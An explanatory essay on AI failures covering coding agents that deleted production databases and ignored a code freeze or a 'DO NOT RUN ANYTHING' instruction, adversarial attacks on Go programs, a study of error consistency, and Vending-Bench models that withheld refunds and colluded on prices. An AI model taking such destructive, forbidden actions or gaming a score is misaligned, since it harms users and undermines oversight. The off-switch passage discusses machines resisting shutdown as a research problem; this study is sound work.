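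These methods should make agents more useful, but they may do less to prevent deletions. A reward for finishing the task favours questions that help to finish it. Asking whether live customers depended on the volume would not have helped the PocketOS agent repair the credentials, so a reward based only on that repair would not encourage the question. To teach an agent to ask it, the reward would also have to reflect any damage the agent does outside the task.

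### Questions the user could not have answered

Asking for permission may not be enough when the user also lacks important information. A request would probably have stopped the Replit agent during the freeze. But on an ordinary day, Lemkin might well have agreed to let it clear the test database, since he did not know that this was also the live one. Crane did not know that the token could delete volumes, and he might have approved the removal of something the agent called a staging volume.

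In both cases, the system itself was the reliable source of information. Before deleting the volume, the PocketOS agent could have looked up which services used it. Its uncertainty was epistemic and easy to resolve this way, whereas asking a person would have resolved it only if that person knew the answer or thought to check.

The same problem affects confirmation messages. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a person typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message. But if the agent writes the request, it will repeat its mistake and ask for permission to delete a staging volume. The hosting company's software has better information, and Crane suggests a warning that names the service using the volume. That would have given him the missing fact when he needed it.

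### Approving without reading

Frequent requests for approval make users more likely to agree automatically. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless commands may not check the next one, just as the operator in Tempe had stopped watching a car that usually drove itself.

Suppose a user reads at most ten requests a day and approves the rest unread. If the agent sends ten, the user reads them all. If it sends 200, and the dangerous one looks like any other, there is a 95% chance that the user approves it unread. The extra requests annoy the user and also make them less safe. A company that runs many agents could also run short of people to answer their requests, as Waymo did.

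This is a strong argument against asking before every command, but a much weaker one against asking only before irreversible steps. The agent in the earlier example took four such steps a week, few enough for a person to read each request properly. The main difficulty is identifying those steps. A command to delete a volume is easy to recognise, but a filter that checks only the command's name would miss a deletion halfway through a long script.

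### Limits that do not depend on the agent

Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in a conversation. On 20 July he wrote that there was no way to enforce a freeze in apps like Replit, and seconds later the agent broke the freeze again. An enforceable freeze would remove the agent's write access to the database, so its interpretation of the instruction would no longer matter.

Replit has since introduced Plan Mode, which lets users discuss work with the agent without changing the code, according to an announcement listed by PulseAugur. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it amounted to a real freeze. Such restrictions can also fail. Crane writes that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in that product's Plan Mode. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

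Replit also gave apps separate development and production databases, and by default restricted the agent to the development one. That would probably have protected Lemkin's live data whatever the agent assumed. But PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, and the agent got out of it by using a token that worked everywhere, so credentials have to be separated as well as data. A post on Replit's forum, *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, describes a loss after the change, in which the agent connected to the wrong production database while still saying that development and production shared one. This is a single user's unconfirmed complaint, but if it is accurate, the agent was still relying on the old design after Replit had improved it.

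Crane and Railway disagree about how far customers could already limit their tokens. Crane writes that every token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that customers could restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, though he concedes that Railway's setup process made the broadest kind easiest to create. PocketOS had created its token only to manage web addresses, so it needed one restricted to a single type of operation, but Abdelwahab lists no ordinary token with that restriction. A token restricted to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

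Narrow permissions have a drawback too. An agent that lacks access to something it needs will get stuck, and a busy user may respond by giving it a broader token. If that happens often, the restrictions will have little effect in practice.

### Making mistakes reversible

Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind. The agent used the API, which programs use to send commands, and the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has now added the 48-hour delay to the API and also delays the deletion of backups.

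This remedy works even if the agent does not notice its mistake and the user approves the command without reading it. It also lets the agent ask fewer questions. In the earlier example of deleting a folder, the agent had to be about 98.9% confident to act without asking. If an undo function cuts the loss from an error from 90 points to 5, 80% is enough. Designers who worry about tiring users with requests have a good reason to work on recovery first.

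Someone still has to discover the mistake in time and know that recovery is possible. Replit's agent said it was not, so the company has given the agent access to the relevant documentation. Replit's help pages now explain that the company keeps a history of both databases, and that only people who can edit a database may restore it.

Some actions cannot be undone. Nobody can make a password secret again once strangers have copied it, and a customer who deletes records for privacy may not want the hosting company to keep them for another two days. Even a quick response can come too late, as it did with the malicious package that Mythos 5 published.

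## Go programs that lose positions they judge as won

The coding agents lacked facts about the systems they were working on, but a program that plays the board game Go has every relevant fact. Both players see the whole board, the rules are fixed and nothing depends on chance. The program can be uncertain only about what follows from the position, which is a matter of calculation. Yet in 2022 researchers found a way to beat Go programs that play far better than any human, and the programs rated their positions as almost certainly won until shortly before they lost.

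### Too many positions to search

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opposing group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, so there are 3^361, or about 10^172, possible arrangements. Roughly 1% of them are legal positions. A computer that checked a billion legal positions a second would need more than 10^153 years to check them all.

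There is probably no shortcut that works for every position, either. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) considers boards of any size, with a compact description of the earlier positions, which players may not repeat. It proves that this version of Go is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Nobody has found a shortcut for the ordinary board, but the proof does not rule one out, because it relies on specially constructed positions.

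Go programs therefore search a tiny part of the game and estimate the rest. KataGo, the strongest open-source program at the time of the attack, uses a neural network with two main outputs: a probability for each possible next move, and an estimate of the chance of winning. A method called Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead. It repeatedly follows a line of moves to a new position, gets the network's estimate for that position, and averages it into the value of every earlier position on the line. Each repetition is called a visit. At KataGo's own turns, the search follows the move with the highest

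average value + α × P × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of positions examined from this point on, n is the number examined after this move, and α sets how much the search explores. Suppose α is 1 and N is 401. A favourite move with an average value of 0.95, P = 0.6 and n = 299 scores 0.99. An unlikely move with a value of 0.90, P = 0.02 and n = 1 scores 1.10, so the search tries it next. By the time n reaches 9 for the unlikely move, that move's score is about 0.94, and the search returns to the favourite.

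KataGo learns by playing against itself. The network learns to imitate the moves that the search prefers and to predict who wins.

### An opponent trained to find mistakes

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary network to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the adversary started with random play, the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

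The researchers first found a weakness in how KataGo passes. A game ends when both players pass, and the adversary tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early. In all 250 sampled games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only three.

The researchers then blocked early passing and trained a new adversary, which found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This also worked against KataGo without the block:

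| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits per move. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary plays poorly against other opponents. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it, and it reached only a beginner's ranking on a public server. Its training used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's, so the researchers had not simply built a stronger program.

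People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, learned it by studying the adversary's games. He then won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help against the strongest program available on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. The paper calls him a Go expert, while *Beyond the Board*, a later post about the research, describes the people who can win this way as amateurs.

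### Why rings deceive the network

In games it lost to the adversary, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it. By then, the ring had usually been impossible to save for several moves.

To check that the ring was responsible, Wang and colleagues compared nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. This altered the score by at most one point and didn't change which groups were safe or doomed, but it dramatically changed the network's evaluation.

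KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails when the group forms a ring. For example, if the method passes information about escape routes from stone to stone, it might count the same route again each time the information travels around the ring.

Ordinary training rarely corrects the error because such rings are rare, and self-play may reinforce it. If neither side recognizes that a ring can be captured, its owner may win, and the network will learn that the position was good. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) looked for this effect in games simple enough to have known answers, by counting positions that were lost under perfect play but won in self-play. It found evidence that such errors corrupt training, although its proposed remedy did not always reduce them.

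### When more search helps

As with reward models, averaging many estimates does not remove an error that they share. Suppose a ring is doomed and a search examines 1,000 positions. In 990 of them the ring is still on the board, and the network gives a 99% chance of winning. In the other ten the ring has been captured, and the network correctly gives 1%. The average is still about 98%. The search can correct this average only after it reaches the capture. As it continues, it then follows the capturing line more often, because that line is now the opponent's best, and the average falls.

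Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to save the game. With 50,000 visits it chose a correct move in five of them, and with 500,000 in eight. More search helps, but an adversary trained against deeper searches learns to set longer traps. In a sample of games against KataGo with ten million visits, the decisive mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in games at 1,600 visits. If ten moves were worth considering at each turn, looking two moves further would multiply the number of sequences to consider by 100. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

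In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon introduced bounded rationality, the idea that decision-makers with limited time and computing power cannot compare every option, so they have to simplify the problem and settle for an option that seems good enough. KataGo simplifies by using its network's estimate in place of the rest of the game. Its 99% estimate roughly means that positions that looked similar to the network led to wins 99% of the time in self-play. A doomed ring looks like a safe group to the network, and the resulting error in the estimate makes KataGo overconfident. Letting the program search longer whenever it is unsure would not solve this, because it is confident in these positions.

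Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, developed a standard for judging such programs, called bounded optimality. A program meets it if no other program running on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. A bounded-optimal Go program can therefore make mistakes, and whether a weakness matters depends on the opponents. A program that never learned about rings might lose almost no extra games to ordinary players, but against the adversary, even a crude check for endangered rings could help more than a large improvement in general play.

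### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for KataGo by training new adversaries against each defended version.

The first defence was to train on examples of the attack. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but further training produced adversaries that beat them with slightly different rings. Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, at 512 visits, without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

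Tseng and colleagues also ran a nine-round arms race in which KataGo trained partly against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo usually learned to beat the adversaries it had already met, but the final adversary still won often. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The training also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original version beat the final one in 66% of games.

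As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, which seemed a plausible reason for KataGo's misjudging large rings. Researchers had already tried widening the area each layer covers, without success, according to a discussion under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. The transformer, trained from scratch to the level of top human players, also lost to ring attacks.

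| Defence | Adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits | Adversary's training as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | 78% | 467% |

The last row is weaker evidence that attacks take little computing power, because the transformer had little training and the adversary had a lot. But most of the adversary's training came from the original attack on KataGo, and the extra training needed to beat the transformer took less computing power than training the transformer did. *ResTNet* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers, which, according to Tseng and colleagues, made the network more robust on ring positions but still left it vulnerable.

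All three defended programs failed a modest test of robustness, because a person of ordinary skill could take over at some point and consistently do much better. An amateur can almost always defeat the ring attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. People find the variants of these attacks about equally easy to handle, but a network that had learned to handle some still failed on others.

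The convolutional design appears not to be the cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its weaknesses. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such methods in another two-player game. The methods made programs harder to exploit, but a specially trained opponent still beat every program more than half the time.

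Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a known attack takes much less computing power than finding a new one. In their arms race, the adversary's training used 18 times as much as KataGo's. If researchers could find attacks with less computation, they might be able to train a program against enough of them to make it robust.

### A correct goal and a losing move

KataGo is misaligned only in the broad sense, because its goal was correct. Its training rewarded winning, and Wang and colleagues tested it under rules it had trained on. It misjudged how to win, whereas the CoinRun agent competently pursued the wrong goal.

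KataGo's search selects moves that lead to a high estimate from its network. This estimate is a proxy for winning, much as a reward model's score is a proxy for quality, and in both cases a system relies on estimates where they are inaccurate. The difference is that unlimited computing power would solve KataGo's problem, because the search could follow every line to the end of the game and use the real result. It would not supply the human judgements that a reward model lacks, or correct a wrong goal. The Go experiments are therefore good evidence that a system with a correct goal and superhuman average performance can still make elementary mistakes, but poor evidence that capable systems acquire wrong goals.

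Another objection is that it takes an adversary to find the failure. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before them. Someone studying ordinary games with the program has little reason to worry about rings.

However, an adversary has to find the weakness only once. KataGo makes the same mistake with many different rings, so a person can learn the attack and repeat it, whereas the errors of the models in the next section vary from one attempt to the next. The attack also works on other programs: Pelrine beat Leela Zero, a separate Go program, without access to its network, and other people have beaten several more. Ordinary matches may not reveal such a weakness. In a digital card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that closely matched programs differed by 28 percentage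 points when each faced an opponent trained to beat it, although this comparison used only one training run per program.

Go programs also make errors when nobody is attacking them, though these are much less dramatic than losing a ring of stones. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested specialised programs on seven problems from a well-known book and found that the programs misjudged rare patterns. Even on a small 9 × 9 board, some of KataGo's evaluations of opening moves changed considerably between 2024 and 2026, according to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), though most of the openings it rated as draws stayed stable. An ordinary opponent may never exploit such errors.

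## Long tasks and inconsistent errors

Language models often fail less predictably than KataGo does with rings. A model that gets a question wrong may get it right on the next attempt, or give a different wrong answer.

Much of the worry about advanced AI is that a system will single-mindedly pursue a goal nobody intended, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that this assumes a very intelligent system would also be very consistent, whereas people are intelligent and often a "hot mess" of conflicting and changing aims. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026), which he co-authored, looked for evidence in language models by measuring how much of a model's error is the same every time and how much varies between attempts.

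### Splitting error in two

Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Its error is the average squared distance between its answers and the right answer, and it has two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of individual answers from the model's own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

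error-incoherence = variance / error

For example, if the right answer is 0:

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 or −3, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The first two models are equally wrong, but only the first is wrong in the same way each time.

In programming tasks, error-incoherence is the chance that a model which failed a test once would pass it on another attempt. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test in 70% of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, bias² is 0.3², or 0.09, and variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Error-incoherence is then 0.21 / (0.09 + 0.21), or 0.7, which equals the pass rate.

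Multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. With squared errors, a model that guesses at random among four options has an error-incoherence of 0.5, not 1, because its average answer, an even spread over the options, is also wrong. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic version of the measure for these questions and found similar trends with squared errors.

### Thirty attempts at each question

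The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. To estimate bias and variance, Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Statisticians usually estimate them by retraining a model several times.

The multiple-choice experiments used GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge). The model answered each question three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples. In the main results, the Claude and OpenAI models gave a probability for every option instead of picking one, so they could express doubt.

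The models attempted each of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified 30 times. They also answered questions on topics such as being disconnected or having their goals changed. Some questions were multiple-choice, with one answer labelled as safe. The open-ended ones had no right answer to measure bias against, so the researchers converted the replies into lists of numbers and measured only how much these varied.

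### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted each model's questions by the average length of its reasoning, or by the number of actions it took in programming tasks. Error-incoherence rose with longer reasoning and with more actions. They say this held across all tasks and models, but that is slightly too strong for the safety questions, where they left out multiple-choice sets with no noticeable trend and the open-ended sets included a few exceptions.

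Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain the trend. To check, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The researchers found the same pattern when they divided the programming attempts by number of actions.

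This controls for the difficulty of the question, but it does not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. For some questions, a short argument may be able to support only one answer, while a long argument can support several. Or a model may reason for longer in the attempts where it is uncertain between two answers. When the researchers increased the reasoning budget in the models' settings, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length alone caused inconsistency, error-incoherence should have risen, so this result favours explanations like the two above.

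It may seem obvious that random errors make up a larger share of the total in longer tasks, but they need not. Suppose each step adds a random error with a variance of 1 and also a constant drift of 0.1 in one direction:

| Steps | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |

Independent random errors partly cancel, while a constant drift keeps adding up. For error-incoherence to rise with length, random differences have to grow faster than independent errors would. This could happen if an early random choice changes the steps the model takes afterwards. Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance accumulates when nothing corrects it, but they did not test any mechanism.

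### Larger models

The effect of a model's size is less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, grouping the questions by difficulty, which they measured by the length of the largest model's reasoning. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

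A model can reduce both bias and variance and still have higher error-incoherence. Suppose a larger model reduces bias² from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2. The total error falls from 8 to 3, but variance makes up 67% of it instead of 50%. Something like this happened on the hardest questions, where bias fell about as fast as on the easy ones but variance fell much more slowly. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar trend on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

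In a controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. They then let each network take 2,048 steps by itself from many starting points. As the networks got larger, they ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

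They also report a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's original post. Four people listed AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measures a few people's opinions, and coherence in this sense differs from consistency between attempts.

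### Averaging several attempts

Averaging reduces random errors because they differ between attempts. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias stayed the same.

If a single answer has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, averaging four answers reduces the variance to 0.75 and the total error from 4 to 1.75. Averaging 32 answers reduces the error to about 1.09. Averaging can't reduce the error below 1, because all the answers share the same bias.

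Averaging also works only when the attempts can be kept separate. A developer can ask for several versions of a program and compare them before using any, but deleting a live database takes effect on the first attempt. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, because the starting point usually can't be restored, but they expect other forms of error correction to have a similar effect.

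### What the measure captures

RobertM (2026) criticised the paper and a blog post about it at length on the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One complaint was about the word "incoherence", which the paper's first version used for the share of error due to variance. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue a goal effectively, but under the paper's definition a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent.

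A reply on behalf of the researchers conceded that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence", but the conference abstract still has the old term. The reply also pointed out that the study did not measure whether a model's errors within a single run are related. Mythos 5 behaved very consistently when it kept to one mistaken course for more than a thousand actions, but if it had taken a different course in each of 30 runs, its errors would still have counted mostly as variance.

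RobertM also objected that error-incoherence is only a share of the error, so it doesn't measure how capable or dangerous a model is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, but it hardly ever fails. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be a much better position, because any unintended goal would differ between copies of the model and change over time.

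The first half of that reply is reasonable, because many copies of a model could hardly cooperate on a harmful plan if each had a different aim. The second half does not follow from the measure, which compares the outcomes of separate runs and cannot show whether a single run stuck to one goal. Some harm also needs no sustained plan, such as the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

### Errors of ability and errors of purpose

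The paper associates bias with misalignment in the narrow sense, meaning the consistent pursuit of a goal the designers did not intend. But a model can also be consistently wrong because it lacks a fact or a skill. RobertM argues that the small networks in the controlled experiment had high bias because they could not follow the path, not because they were pursuing a different goal. The same applies to a model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question.

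A model's bias on a benchmark is therefore only weak evidence of whether its goal is right or wrong. A model could answer every science question correctly and still have a wrong goal that doesn't affect those answers, just as the CoinRun agent looked perfectly aligned while the coin was at the end of the level.

RobertM is mainly worried about a model that hides its aims during testing, and says the paper "basically assumes away" this possibility. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, because such a model would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted, which the framework classifies as bias. He is right about the classification, but measuring the bias requires observing the outcome, and a model that behaves well whenever it is tested would not show it.

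One commenter defended the paper's relevance with an argument about the CoinRun agent. A highly capable system with the wrong goal should fail consistently, because it has the skill to achieve that goal. If capable models mostly fail inconsistently, that counts somewhat against the theory that skills generalise to new situations better than intended goals do. This seems a fair inference about the failures researchers can observe, but it also does not account for those they cannot.

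Another commenter pointed out that random behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. This would be a problem for anyone who applied the paper's measure to an agent's individual moves in a game or negotiation, but it doesn't affect the paper's own tests, which have fixed right answers or outcomes.

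### Whether the trend extends to newer models

The models in the study were among the best available in summer 2025, as Hägele and colleagues note in the revised blog post. Applying the results to current or future models requires extrapolation.

RobertM thinks the evidence on size leans against the paper's emphasis. For example, larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of MMLU questions. Sohl-Dickstein, by contrast, considers three settings and finds that more intelligent systems are clearly less consistent in two of them, the survey and the small networks. The results are mixed in the third, which is the only one that tests real language models, so his more cautious conclusion, that larger models do not reliably make more consistent errors, fits the data better.

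He also argues that progress in AI has depended on trends that held from toy systems to intelligent models, so measured trends should predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. This is a good argument for measuring, but the trends he has in mind concern a model's total error, which falls smoothly with size. The split between bias and variance on hard questions is noisy and differs between model families, so extrapolating from it is much less reliable.

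The paper also makes a theoretical argument. A language model is a system that moves from one state to the next, and very few of all possible systems of that kind reliably pursue a fixed objective. RobertM responds by quoting a reply he got from Claude Opus 4.5, that very few of them produce grammatical English either, yet training achieves that. Sohl-Dickstein agrees and says his point was that every useful property takes hard work. AI companies are working hard to make models reliable over long tasks. Sohl-Dickstein thinks this will reduce the total number of errors without favouring either kind, so the remaining errors could still be mostly inconsistent.

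Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post and revised it. He said the researchers had written it much more hastily than the paper. The post now describes the results as "a piece of evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. RobertM accepts that the paper could honestly have reported its most robust finding, about the length of reasoning and action.

### Small errors over many steps

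Even rare errors matter in a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten lets a system complete a task ten times as long at the same overall success rate. Hägele and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues, which also argues that small gains in reliability per step make a large difference over a long run.

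The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents often notice a failed command and try again. Suppose the 100 steps consist of ten blocks of ten, and the agent can redo a block once if it fails a reliable test at the end. Each block then succeeds about 99.1% of the time instead of 90.4%, and the whole task about 91% instead of 37%.

That improvement depends on the errors being inconsistent. If the agent makes the same mistake whenever it tries a particular block, the second attempt fails too. The test also has to detect the mistake, and the agent must be able to undo the work.

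### Two time horizons

METR's time horizons show how quickly reliability declines as tasks get longer. METR records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, most of them in software, and then tests models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

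This gap is wider than random errors at a steady rate would produce. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of work, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon (log 0.5 / log 0.8). A 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would then correspond to an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes.

A likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the model does well on some long tasks and badly on some short ones. A success rate of 50% could mean that the model completes each task in half of its attempts, or that it always completes half of the tasks and never the others. Retrying a failed task will often work in the first case but never in the second. Both cases can produce the same horizon, so there is good reason to repeat each task many times, as Hägele and colleagues did.

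The figures are also imprecise. METR's range for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon extended from under 2 hours to more than 20. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the gap is hard to measure for the most capable models.

### A simulated year in business

Some tests consist of one very long task. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business, which meant ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each job is easy, but a run could involve more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread the delivery schedule. This looks like the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues describe, since the same model could do well in one run and fail in the next.

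The current version lasts a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that it adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. The company behind the test publishes average final balances over five runs, and the leading models in September 2026 were as follows, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*:

| Model | Average balance | Margin | Margin as a share of balance |
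|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 | 14% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 | 18% |

Astra has both the highest balance and the smallest margin. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by only $245, far less than either model's margin, and its results vary more. Five runs are too few to rule out occasional severe failures. A model that failed severely in 10% of runs would have a 59% chance of completing five runs without such a failure.

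Andon Labs calculates that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. If that is the target, these models' errors are overwhelmingly consistent. Astra falls short by about $47,500 on average. Even if its margin is a standard error, which would mean that individual runs vary by about $2,400, variance accounts for less than 1% of its squared error. The same is true of Opus 5.

This shows that errors in a very long task need not be mostly random. It is consistent with the finding that error-incoherence rises with length, because it concerns one task of fixed length. It also illustrates RobertM's point about ability, since the models presumably fall short because they are not very good at business, rather than because they have a goal other than making money.

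Some of what the models do to make money is a different sort of problem. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 beat its rivals partly by avoiding refunds and coordinating prices. In a later version of the simulation with competing machines, the models could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

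The score counts only the final balance, so withholding a refund improves it. Hägele and colleagues allow for this by dividing bias into two parts:

bias = deviation from the training objective + deviation of that objective from what the designers intended

The researchers believe the second part of the bias was negligible in their tests, where the right answers were clear. They expect it to dominate when designers specify the objective poorly, because greater capability reduces variance and the first part of the bias but not the second. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designers did not intend) and on objectives that fail to capture what designers want.

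## Agents kept uncertain about their goal

Most of the systems described so far pursued an objective as if it were exactly what their designers wanted. Some researchers propose building systems that treat the objective as only partly learned, which would give the systems a reason to accept correction.

Keeping an agent uncertain about its goal is a proposed response to the problem that machines may resist being switched off. Stuart Russell argues that a machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot finish its task once it is off.

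### A robot with an off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action whose value to a human is u. Its aim is to maximise that value, but it is uncertain what u is. It has three options:

- It can act without consulting the human, which is worth E[u], the average of u over the robot's beliefs.
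- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human who knows u allows the action if u is above 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Deferring therefore produces u or 0, whichever is larger. That result is never less than u and never less than 0, and the same must be true of the averages:

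E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of its alternatives. Deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the action's utility u is 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting has an expected utility of 6 − 8 = −2, while deferring to the human has one of 6, because the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

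Waiting helps the robot only because the human's decision depends on u. If the switch instead stopped the robot at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. A robot has a reason to keep its off switch only if it treats the human's decision as evidence about the action.

### Humans who make mistakes

In the earlier example of deleting a folder, asking had a price but the answer was always right. Here asking is free, but real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6. That is still much better than acting or switching off, but the advantage disappears when the robot is very confident:

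| Confidence that u is 10 | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
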